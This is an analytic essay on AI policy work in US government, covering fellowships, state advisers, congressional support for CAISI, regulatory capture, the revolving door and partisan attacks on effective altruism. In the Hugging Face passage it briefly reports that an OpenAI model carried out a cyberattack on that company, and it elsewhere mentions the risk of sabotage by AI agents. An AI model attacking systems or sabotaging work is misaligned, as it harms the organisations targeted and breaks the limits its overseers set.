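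The second experiment measured what mayors did. The researchers randomly selected 881 of the 1,818 mayors at a national convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local presenter explained the evidence that such letters work and gave out a short brief. Of the invited mayors, 37.9% came. Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. Among municipalities whose mayors had not been invited, 32% were using the letters. Attending the session raised the probability of using them by about ten percentage points.

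That figure applies to mayors who attended. Averaged over everyone invited, the gain is a little under four points, which is still large for a 45-minute session. This average is a better guide to what an adviser can expect from inviting busy people to a briefing.

The mayors already wanted more tax revenue. The letters were cheap and uncontroversial, and a mayor could adopt them without anyone else's vote. Hjort and colleagues deliberately chose an easy policy, and they acknowledge that a plain recommendation without research behind it might have worked as well. The result fits Hall and Deardorff's theory better than it first appears to, because the researchers gave mayors a better way to reach a goal they already had and showed no sign of changing anyone's goals.

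A salaried official's position is most like that of the presenter in this experiment when the official advises someone who can act alone. An agency head who already wants to prevent cyberattacks might adopt a better test after one good briefing. A member of Congress who hears the same briefing needs hundreds of colleagues to agree to change a law, and companies that would have to pay for the change will brief those colleagues too.

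### Fellows in Congress

The nonprofit TechCongress pays technologists to spend a year in congressional offices, supplying the kind of labour Hall and Deardorff describe. Travis Moore founded it after six years on the staff of a Democratic House member, where he struggled to find experts on technology. He modelled it on a fellowship that brings health professionals to Congress. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) reports that TechCongress has placed 140 people over about a decade, and that 16 more started in January 2026 in offices of both parties.

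Victoria Houed applied to TechCongress in 2019 because she wanted to work on consumer protection. She was placed in the Speaker's office, where she worked on a bill to extend broadband to underserved areas and helped write an antitrust report on digital markets. She told Roll Call that she had expected good ideas to count for more. In practice, a person's influence depended more on seniority, committee and closeness to the leadership. This fits Hall and Deardorff's expectation that lobbyists seek out the offices that can get the most done. Houed later worked on AI policy at the Commerce Department, and in 2025 she helped start a nonprofit that aims to make government more capable.

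Lars Erik Schonander had briefed congressional staff for a think tank, but felt odd advising them without having worked in Congress. He then spent a year with the Senate Small Business Committee under Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, and helped draft proposals to renew a multibillion-dollar programme that funds research by small companies.

Neither fellow spent the year on AI safety, which is consistent with the worked example. Fellows are extra staff, and the office decides what they work on. A specialist who wants to work on advanced AI should therefore care a good deal about which office they join. They should also expect to spend many weeks on whatever the member needs, partly because this earns the staff's trust.

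The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a fellowship with a narrower focus, mainly on AI and biotechnology. Its founder, Remco Zwetsloot, told Schneider that it places people in think tanks, or in government for up to two years. It takes lawyers as well as machine-learning researchers, and looks for people who want to serve the public and will work effectively for their host office. Horizon's funders have attracted criticism, but the basic model is common in Washington.

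Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, reports that Horizon had placed more than 50 fellows in the House, the Senate, several departments and think tanks. It also says that every fellow had found a placement and that everyone who had finished had stayed in policy or public service. Moore says two-thirds of TechCongress's former fellows move into public service or nonprofit work.

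These figures describe careers, and the programmes select people who already want such careers, so some of them would probably have gone into public service anyway. Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the fellowship's effect on careers with confidence, although the fellows it interviewed said Horizon had influenced their decision.

The retention figures don't measure fellows' effect on policy. A fellow who spent twenty years on congressional committees without altering a bill would count as a success, while one who fixed a dangerous definition and returned to industry six months later would not. A better test would compare the work of offices that received a fellow with that of similar offices that wanted one but did not get one.

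### Advisers in California

In June 2026, the California Council on Science and Technology, a nonprofit that advises state policymakers, placed two advisers in state agencies to work on advanced AI from the start (CCST, 2026). The council employs them under a memorandum of understanding with each agency. According to the council, this keeps their scientific perspective independent while they work alongside the agency's leaders.

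Michael Chen, who previously worked at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, advises the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services on serious safety incidents and the risks of developers using their models internally, including sabotage by AI agents. He reports to Matthew Sage, who commands the state's cybersecurity centre. SB 53, a 2025 state law, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the office and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office therefore needs someone who can judge whether those assessments are thorough or merely reassuring.

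Justin Norman, a machine-learning engineer and former technical director at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, advises the Department of Technology. He assesses how progress in AI affects the definitions and thresholds in the state's safety legislation, and helps prepare recommendations to the legislature. The chip controls of 2022 showed how much can depend on one threshold. Norman's post gives him a regular way to advise legislators on such questions without having to build the relationship himself.

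The subsidy theory helps explain why these posts look promising. A congressional office can move a fellow from AI to broadband, whereas these agencies have legal duties on AI that somebody must carry out. The two advisers started too recently for anyone to judge their effect. Their influence will depend on whether CCST and the agencies keep the posts going, because a threshold that is right in 2026 may be wrong by 2028.

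### What allies in Congress can do for an agency

Legislators can also help officials. In a letter of 26 June 2026 to Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, for example, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish. He copied the treasury and commerce secretaries, the director of the NSA and the White House chief of staff, so the letter went to everyone with a say in the matter.

Budd presented publication as a way to help American companies compete with China. He praised the NSA's expertise and proposed that it work with CAISI. He did not mention loss of human control. An official who cares mainly about that risk may find such an ally disappointing, but Budd's argument was better suited to the people he was writing to.

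His evidence came largely from CAISI's published work, including its evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026. By publishing this work, CAISI had openly provided the kind of help that Hall and Deardorff describe. A sympathetic senator could cite the findings without a private source inside the centre. The longer the ban lasts, the fewer recent findings CAISI's supporters will be able to cite.

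The letter did not achieve its main aim, since CAISI had not resumed publishing its research by November. Hall and Miler, who in 2008 extended the subsidy theory to agency oversight, offer a possible reason. They argue that intervening takes a legislator time and effort, which signals to officials that they may face an investigation or some other penalty if they ignore her. Budd made a polite request without any threat. A hearing with Cairncross as a witness would have been a stronger signal, but it would have meant a public dispute with a president of Budd's own party.

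Congress can give an agency more lasting help through legislation and funding. Jay Obernolte's bill to establish CAISI in law, H.R. 9363, has supporters in both parties, and the House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. The bill would double the centre's allocation to $20 million a year. Obernolte also offered an amendment to raise the sum to $100 million, according to FedScoop, but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

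CAISI would still have less than a quarter of UK AISI's budget at $20 million, but more than UK AISI at $100 million. At the committee's July hearing, Kratsios supported more money but did not endorse a figure. The day before, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Obernolte used the incident to argue that CAISI's work was urgent. He already had a bill when the incident opened what Kingdon would call a policy window.

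Establishing CAISI in statute would make it harder to abolish, because a president cannot repeal a law. It would not guarantee the centre's funding, or its ability to publish unless Congress wrote that into the bill. A bill of this kind normally authorises spending, but the appropriations committees decide each year how much an agency gets. CAISI therefore needs supporters on those committees as well as on the science committee.

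By the July hearing, the bill had cleared only committee. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats control. The unanimous vote and Lofgren's support for the larger sum suggest that a new version could survive the change of majority.

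## Capture by companies or by funders

An adviser whom legislators trust is valuable to whoever pays that adviser. Critics of AI policy work in Washington often describe the result as capture. Some think AI companies have captured the offices that should test and restrain them, while others think a network of donors has captured parts of Congress by paying for its staff. Officials may also drift towards the outlook of the agency they joined to change, but this is co-optation, which can happen without any outside group wanting it.

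### What counts as capture

The classic account of capture by companies is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argues that industries usually acquire the regulation they live under, and that it works mainly for their benefit. A government can give companies things they can't get from the market, such as subsidies, fixed prices and barriers against new competitors. Companies tend to win these because they have more at stake than anyone else. Suppose a rule moves $100 million a year from 100 million households to five companies. Each household loses $1, so hardly anyone will spend an hour finding out about the rule, while each company gains $20 million and has good reason to spend heavily on lobbying.

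Stigler's theory explains why capture should be common, but it can't establish whether capture happened in a given case, because a rule that helps a company may help the public too. Daniel Carpenter, the historian of agency autonomy, and David Moss proposed a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone who alleges capture has to give a defensible account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and towards the interest of the group that gained, and show that the group intended this and did enough to plausibly cause it. Without an account of the public interest, people can call any policy they dislike "capture". The test also requires evidence of intent because a group may benefit from a rule it never sought.

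The test is especially useful for AI because critics fear two opposite kinds of capture. A licensing law might protect the leading companies from new rivals, as Stigler would predict. If no law passes, the same companies may have lobbied successfully against one, which Carpenter calls corrosive capture. Without some view of what the public needs, critics could describe almost any AI policy as captured.

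Carpenter and Moss defined capture with regulated industries in mind. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected risks of AI, also counts officials as captured if they serve other special interest groups, which would include donors. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a still broader definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who included any process through which special interests affect what the state does. That seems too broad to be much use, since a patients' group that persuaded a regulator to fix a bad rule would by this definition have captured the regulator. It makes more sense to count any organised group as a possible captor but keep Carpenter and Moss's three conditions.

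AI is a likely subject for capture under any definition. *Law Proofing the Future* points to fast innovation, a few companies with most of the resources, and regulators who know much less than the companies do. Officials who recognise their own ignorance ask experts for help, many of whom work for the companies. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the Trump White House, added in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that capture need not involve corruption and that AI companies are not the only group to worry about. Lawyers, hospitals, universities and media companies stand to lose from AI, and they might press a central regulator to protect them.

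### Capture through a shared outlook

James Kwak, a law professor, used the term "cultural capture" for a form of influence that needs no bribe, threat or promise of a job. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, he asked why American regulators were so sympathetic to banks before the 2008 financial crisis. He suggested that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. Cultural capture matters most when the evidence is unclear and officials have to rely partly on whom they trust.

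AI testing offices fit this description well. Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving, two of UK AISI's senior technical staff, both worked at OpenAI, as did CAISI's Paul Christiano. They share a profession, and probably some friends, with the people whose models they test. The companies also have the best computers and pay the highest salaries, so a government evaluator may assume that company researchers know better.

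UK AISI has found serious flaws in every leading model, which is somewhat reassuring, since evaluators who went easy on their friends would probably have reported fewer. Cultural capture could still affect which questions they ask. People who have spent their careers building AI may be more likely to ask how a company can fix a model than whether it should have built the model at all.

Kwak's idea does not fit easily with Carpenter and Moss's requirement of intent. A company that hires popular former officials may be deliberately cultivating a shared outlook, but two researchers who became friends at graduate school are not. If policy drifts away from the public interest because of such friendships, the harm is the same, but it does not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition.

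### Interviews on company influence

Most of the evidence on AI companies' influence comes from people who watch policy closely. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about the United States for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that put too much weight on some goals.

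Fifteen of the 17 interviewees mentioned agenda-setting. Companies can steer discussion towards some problems and away from others, spread the view that regulation is harmful, and supply the standards and measurements that officials treat as the default. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying legislators. Ten mentioned academic capture, in which companies influence research agendas or promote particular researchers. Nine mentioned companies' management of information, seven mentioned cultural capture through status, and seven mentioned media capture.

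These figures show how many experts thought of each channel, not how much each channel changed policy. Agenda-setting may also be easy for experts to suspect and hard to prove, because there is seldom a record of what a committee would otherwise have discussed.

Older research on other industries comes closer to measuring effects. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared almost 1,700 public comments on more than 30 federal rules with the agencies' final decisions. They found that business commenters influenced the final rules and other commenters did not. The study would be hard to repeat for advanced AI because federal agencies have issued few binding rules on it.

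More recent work on AI has mostly refined the list of channels for capture. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, classifies the ways large AI companies affect regulation and the public story about it. It borrows remedies from campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries, including binding rules for contact between governments and companies.

Wei and colleagues' first recommendation was more technical expertise in government and civil society. They also recommended independent funding, stronger ethics rules and better access for civil society groups. More expertise and independent funding are hard to combine when government will not pay for the experts, as the argument over the Horizon fellowship showed.

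### The Horizon fellows

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023, made the best-known charge of capture by a donor. The donor was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy had effectively created the Horizon Institute for Public Service in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. By autumn 2023, Horizon's programme was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

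Some Horizon fellows were close to the main negotiations. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on three senators, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, to help him with AI legislation. Each of the three had a Horizon fellow who worked on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to require companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI.

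Politico combined two accusations. One was that the donor was using fellows to shift Congress's attention from present dangers, such as biased systems and threats to privacy, to speculative ones. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought this would produce "fundamentally inappropriate" policies. The other was that the policies would help companies with ties to the donor, because requiring licences would keep out their competitors.

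Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said that Horizon did not select applicants for their belief in long-term risks or direct fellows to particular offices, and that it now operated independently. He did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the donor had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows.

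The evidence on intent is mixed. A document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. These criteria show that the donor hoped to bring people with its concerns into government, but they do not amount to an ideological test. The wording no longer appeared on Horizon's page about the fellowship when Politico looked.

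Politico's stronger evidence of an effort to change policy concerned someone outside the fellowship. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the think tank RAND, emailed a licensing proposal to several members of a network of policy groups. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND, which received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring, said the document was not yet final and that funders did not influence its recommendations. Think tanks routinely send drafts to congressional staff, but it is harder for opponents to challenge a proposal they cannot read.

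There is little sign that the fellows shifted policy. The plan for AI legislation that Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published in May 2024 asked for $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence and did not call for licences. Congress has not passed a licensing law since. Several of the offices told Politico that senior staff supervised the fellows or that the fellows worked mainly on other things. The offices had an obvious reason to say so, but their account is consistent with the experience of the TechCongress fellows who ended up working on broadband and small business.

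The fellows may have changed which dangers senators worried about, even though no law followed. The two sides disagree about whether that would have been a move away from the public interest. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill millions of people will see a neglected subject getting some attention. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a co-author of the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the same concerns "speculative science fiction". Carpenter and Moss's test can't settle this disagreement, but it does show that much of the argument about capture was an argument about AI.

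The accusation about companies is easier to assess, and the ties behind it were real. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and had a senior officer on Anthropic's board. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Levine answered that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work, that the officer had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden rich companies and spare small ones. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy.

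Whether such rules favour large companies depends on which models they cover. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and half the revenue of a company with $20 million. But if the law covers only the very largest models, the small company pays nothing until it tries to build one. Levine was therefore probably right about most start-ups, though the critics were probably right about the few that hoped to compete with OpenAI.

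The companies' later behaviour counts against the idea that they were using the donor's network to get the laws they wanted. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic harm from the largest models. One of its sponsors was an affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, which had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. The companies had already disagreed about licences in 2023. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported them, while Jack Clark of Anthropic said they looked like "picking winners".

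Politico showed that a donor with strong views had placed sympathetic people near important decisions, but not that anyone had captured those decisions. It also found a conflict of interest, which exists whenever someone's ties could bias their judgement, whether or not they do. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on any issue where their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure and thought that paying through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide the donor.

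A harsher version of Politico's report spread quickly. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, wrote that Open Philanthropy was influencing policy covertly. This overstates the secrecy, since Politico had found many of the fellows and their placements on Horizon's own website. But a voter who met one of these fellows in a senator's office could not easily have learned who was paying the fellow.

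### Fellows with industry money

When Politico questioned them, Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out that other organizations paid for technical congressional fellows. One was the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has placed scientists in Congress since 1973. In December 2023, Politico reported that AAAS had set up a group of six AI fellows with substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. Two of the six worked for Heinrich and Rounds, whose offices already had Horizon fellows.

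The funders' motive is easier to identify here. The companies sold AI systems or the chips that run them, and the senators were deciding whether to regulate those products. A rule on advanced models could cost Nvidia or Microsoft a great deal of money, whereas Open Philanthropy's strongest interest was in an idea. Anyone who objected to the Horizon fellows because of the donor's ties to AI companies should have objected more strongly to fellows those companies were helping to fund.

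But the evidence for capture is no better. AAAS, a large scientific society with its own reputation to protect, stood between the companies and the fellows. A company might also give money for goodwill, or because its executives believe that Congress understands too little about AI. Nobody has shown that any of the six changed a bill to suit a funder. The worst effect could be hard to detect, because a fellow who hopes to work at Google in two years might never suggest an amendment that Google would dislike, and this would leave no record.

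Congress would find it hard to refuse such help, because an office that turned away both programmes would lose its technical staff and still hear from lobbyists. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro, about 23 times what Open Philanthropy set aside for Horizon's first fellows.

### From the White House to the AI companies

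Companies can also hire people who already know the government. Dean Ball, Thomas Lind and Sihao Huang all worked on AI in the Trump administration and went to OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026. Such moves raise the worry that former officials may use their contacts to get favours for the company, and that officials still in office may go easy on a company they hope to join.

Ball is the best-known case. According to The Next Web (2026), he was a senior adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and a main author of the administration's AI Action Plan. He left government in August 2025 and worked as a commentator before joining OpenAI in July 2026. There he leads a new team that studies the risks of advanced AI, its effects on jobs, and relations between AI companies, governments and society. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) presented the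 hire as a gain for a company already good at dealing with Washington, but noted that Ball often criticised both the industry and the government.

It is doubtful that OpenAI gained influence by hiring Ball. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reported that within two weeks of his start, a senior administration official and a key adviser were publicly attacking his views on regulation. According to a summary by SmarterX, three officials told the New York Post that Ball had exaggerated his role in the Action Plan and that colleagues had regularly ignored his ideas. They also warned that hiring him could damage OpenAI's relationship with the White House. Their account of his work may be unfair because they are angry with him, but that anger alone makes it unlikely that he could get OpenAI a favour. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that a lobbyist's contact loses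 its value when the contact leaves office, but Ball's contacts may have lost their value while still in office.

Lind's job was less public and probably more useful. He was the senior adviser who led policy work for Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, with an emphasis on national security and China, according to INSA's *Thomas Lind*. Cairncross's office of a few dozen people reportedly led much of the drafting of the June 2026 order on advanced AI, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a newsletter from the Horizon Institute. About two weeks after Trump signed the order, Axios reported that Lind planned to leave. Someone in his position would know how officials meant to carry out the order and which parts they still disagreed about.

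This shows how valuable such a person could be to an AI company, but there is no public evidence that Lind favoured one while in government. The order also gave security agencies a larger role, which did not obviously benefit the companies.

Research on other agencies suggests that the prospect of a company job can make officials either more lenient or stricter. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But in a study of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) found that hopes of a private job generally seemed to make lawyers enforce the law harder, perhaps to show their skill. Finding a dangerous flaw likewise gives companies a good reason to hire an AI evaluator. The risk of capture is greater when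 an official has to approve something, as when CAISI judged whether Anthropic had fixed its models.

The companies recruit from both parties. Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board in February 2026, the Washington Examiner reported. In September, OpenAI hired Jessica Schumer, an Obama administration official and the Senate Democratic leader's daughter, along with a Republican who had worked for the speaker of Georgia's House, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026). OpenAI made them responsible for policy in different regions, which suggests it wanted people with good relationships there whichever party was in charge.

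The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, has counted more than 100 former senior Biden officials who joined the AI industry, including 22 at OpenAI. In *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026), it argues that a future Democratic administration should not bring them back in senior posts, especially in AI policy or purchasing. The count shows how many people have divided loyalties to manage, but not what the companies got from hiring them. A blanket ban would also exclude officials who had been strict with the industry.

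### Safeguards

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt and has the fewest opponents. If a senator's website named each outside-paid fellow and the original source of the money, journalists and rival groups could check whether the office's work tended to favor those funders. Naming only the intermediary would not be enough, because few voters could trace a Horizon fellow to Moskovitz or an AAAS fellow to Nvidia.

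Disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can fail to protect the person who receives the advice. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. The researchers paid some advisers more when participants guessed high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and participants did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

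Recusal, which means staying out of decisions that affect one's own interests, deals with the conflict directly. Paul Christiano's appointment to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026 shows how serious its drawbacks can be. He joined the board's safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial arm. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* described him as a current adviser to the US government, while Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) called him a former official.

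If Christiano remained a federal employee, the main conflict-of-interest statute would treat OpenAI's financial interests as his own, because it covers any organisation in which an official serves as a director. Without a waiver, he would have to stay out of the government's tests of OpenAI's models, a serious loss for a centre of about 30 people. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he did not mention his government work or any recusal, though he may well have made arrangements privately. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years and wrote that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour they can verify. Those statements suggest that the company has not captured him, but the rule exists so that nobody has to guess whether an official is sincere.

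Recusal works badly for fellows, because a specialist whom a donor pays to work on AI can't stay out of AI policy and still do the job. Stretton's proposal would have ended the Horizon and AAAS placements on AI, unless the fellows had moved to subjects their funders did not care about. A milder version would let fellows explain a bill but not draft it, although in a small office the person who explains a definition often ends up writing it.

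Pooled funding weakens any one donor's influence over a fellow, but it protects against capture only if the donors want different things. The five companies behind the AAAS fellows competed with one another, but all stood to gain from light regulation, so pooling their money did little to balance their influence. A pool that included AI companies, civil rights groups, unions and Coefficient Giving would be much better, provided no contributor could choose the fellows or the offices they join.

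Cooling-off periods limit what people can do after they leave government. American law bars many senior executive-branch officials from lobbying their old agency for a year, and permanently bars former officials from representing a company on specific disputes or contracts they personally handled. They can still join an AI company immediately and advise it behind the scenes on the policies they helped write. Ball left government almost a year before he joined OpenAI, so a one-year ban on lobbying would have made little difference to him. It could matter more for someone who went directly from an office like Lind's.

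Britain's rules are broader on paper. Rishi Sunak, who set up UK AISI as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. The committee that vetted such appointments told him not to lobby the government for two years after leaving office, but it had no legal power to enforce this.

A complete ban on industry jobs would reduce the risk further, but it would also drive away recruits. Michael Kratsios' plan for tours of duty, for example, depends on specialists being able to return to industry. A ban on contacting former colleagues, combined with early disclosure of job talks, would drive away far fewer recruits.

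Paying technologists with public money removes the need for an outside funder. A hundred technologists for Congress, at $150,000 each including benefits, would cost $15 million a year. They would still have friends in the industry and might want to work there afterwards, so Congress would need the other rules as well. Zwetsloot told Politico that he hoped fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary because government offices would have their own permanent experts. Congress once had some in its Office of Technology Assessment, which it closed in 1995 to save about $20 million a year.

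## Ties to a party, a leader or a movement

Even if Congress paid its own technologists, Republicans might still distrust one who had worked for a Democratic president. This is an example of ideological entanglement, in which a person, agency or cause is tied to a party, leader or movement and other people judge it by that tie. Entanglement differs from capture, which changes decisions, because it can ruin trust in decisions that are still sound. For example, an evaluator who has not been captured might correctly report that a model can plan a cyberattack, and half of Congress might ignore her because of who appointed her.

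Specialists who work in government are tied to the administration they serve, whatever they think of the president. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) listed Dean Ball as a villain for his part in Trump's AI Action Plan, within weeks of Trump officials attacking him for his views on regulation. A tie to a party usually requires a further act, such as donating, campaigning or working for one of its legislators.

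A tie to a movement is vaguer, and in AI policy the movement is nearly always effective altruism. It began among philosophers and students at Oxford around 2009. Its members use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with money or time. Its first causes were mainly poverty and disease, but some members came to see advanced AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity, and its donors have funded much of the work on AI safety. The movement has no leader, so nobody has the authority to say who belongs, and opponents can apply the label to people who reject it.

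### The objection

Critics of inside work argue that specialists who serve one side make AI safety look like that side's cause. When the other side wins, it cancels their work and refuses to hire them or anyone like them. The presidency changed party in 2017, 2021 and 2025, so an insider's gains might last four years, while the hostility might last much longer.

The next administration's hostility to existing AI policies counts against working in government only if that work caused the hostility. If the administration would have cancelled the same policies anyway, because AI companies wanted fewer rules or because its officials thought the danger was imaginary, staying outside government would not have saved them. Inside work might also have a weaker effect, by giving evidence to opponents who were already hostile.

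### The end of the Biden order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed an order directing officials to find and undo measures taken under Biden's order.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, as the objection predicts, but Biden's insiders probably had little to do with it. He revoked 78 of Biden's executive actions that day, including many unrelated to AI. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the AI order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. The second complaint was mostly about bias and speech. Biden's order covered discrimination and workers' rights as well as catastrophic risks, so it bundled the work of officials who cared only about catastrophic risks with policies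 that Republicans already opposed.

Fortune (2025) reported that Trump's replacement for Biden's AI rules began to take shape on the podcasts of Silicon Valley billionaires and drew on the ideas of technology figures who had backed his campaign. These industry figures would have wanted lighter rules no matter who had written Biden's.

Some of the substance of the earlier policy came back. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the executive order of 2 June 2026 and a national security memorandum four days later as a turn towards caution by an administration that had placed relatively few restrictions on companies. The testing centre founded under Biden also survived under a new name. An executive order is the easiest kind of policy for a successor to cancel, so the episode is a better argument for putting policies in statute than for staying out of government.

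Two later attacks were possible only because their targets had worked in government rather than staying at think tanks. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) reported that Jason Matheny had used a little-known law to hire staff for the Biden White House who went on to push for policies Anthropic supported. Matheny and his hires had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, which some people called a conflict of interest. The Washington Examiner had run a similar investigation of placed fellows the previous November. Both stories appeared more than nine months after Trump revoked the order, so they can't explain the revocation.

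### Collin Burns

Accounts of Collin Burns's removal differ. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that CAISI's new director was asked to resign, and that the White House acted after realising he used to work for Anthropic.

The Commerce Department's version is blander. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department chose Burns, then selected Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. The department praised Fall's scientific leadership but did not explain why it replaced Burns.

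The accounts conflict on whether Burns had started, and the department gave no reason. The Post's explanation is the more likely one, given how badly the administration and Anthropic were getting on. In autumn 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had accused the company of "fearmongering", and the White House disliked its ethical objections to some government uses of its models, including surveillance, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Early in 2026 talks with the Pentagon over classified use broke down. The government then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation it usually keeps for foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

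It was reasonable to hesitate over Burns because CAISI tests Anthropic's models. But recusal could have addressed much of that concern, and Paul Christiano had worked at the centre despite his years at OpenAI.

Burns's case is much better evidence that a tie can outweigh expertise than that inside work causes hostility. The department had judged him qualified before someone objected, and he lost the job because of a quarrel between his former employer and the government. The case is poor evidence about the effects of inside work because he had barely done any. Under the delegation model, an official loses discretion when superiors merely suspect bias, but Burns lost the job itself.

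The government was more forgiving of Anthropic's products. Boak and O'Brien (2026) report in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* that on 17 April the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was planning to meet Dario Amodei about the company's Mythos model. Mitchell notes that the National Security Agency was reportedly already using Mythos. Officials could not replace Mythos as easily as they could replace a director of CAISI.

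### The attacks of September 2026

In September 2026 an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. Three days later Amodei published an essay that called for slower development. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind broadly agreed with him.

Trump called the danger from AI a hoax. *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that he wrote that the people warning about it were "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". The Pentagon's technology office posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, who runs that office, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". Three weeks later Trump made Michael one of the leaders of the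 Super Intelligence Force, so a specialist with known links to effective altruism now has a declared opponent near the top of federal AI policy.

About a week after the Pentagon posted its slogan, a memo against effective altruism began to circulate in the White House. A political adviser to Trump who did not work there wrote it. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained a copy, report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that the adviser accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and called Amodei one of its founders. Amodei says he isn't a member.

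These attacks followed a policy dispute that company executives had started. None of the people who called for a slowdown worked for the government. The administration feared that slower development would help China and bring down a stock market that AI shares had lifted, according to Forlini (2026) in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. Some companies joined in for their own reasons. The chief technology officer of Palantir, a defence contractor, compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism, according to Yáñez-Richards (2026) in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*.

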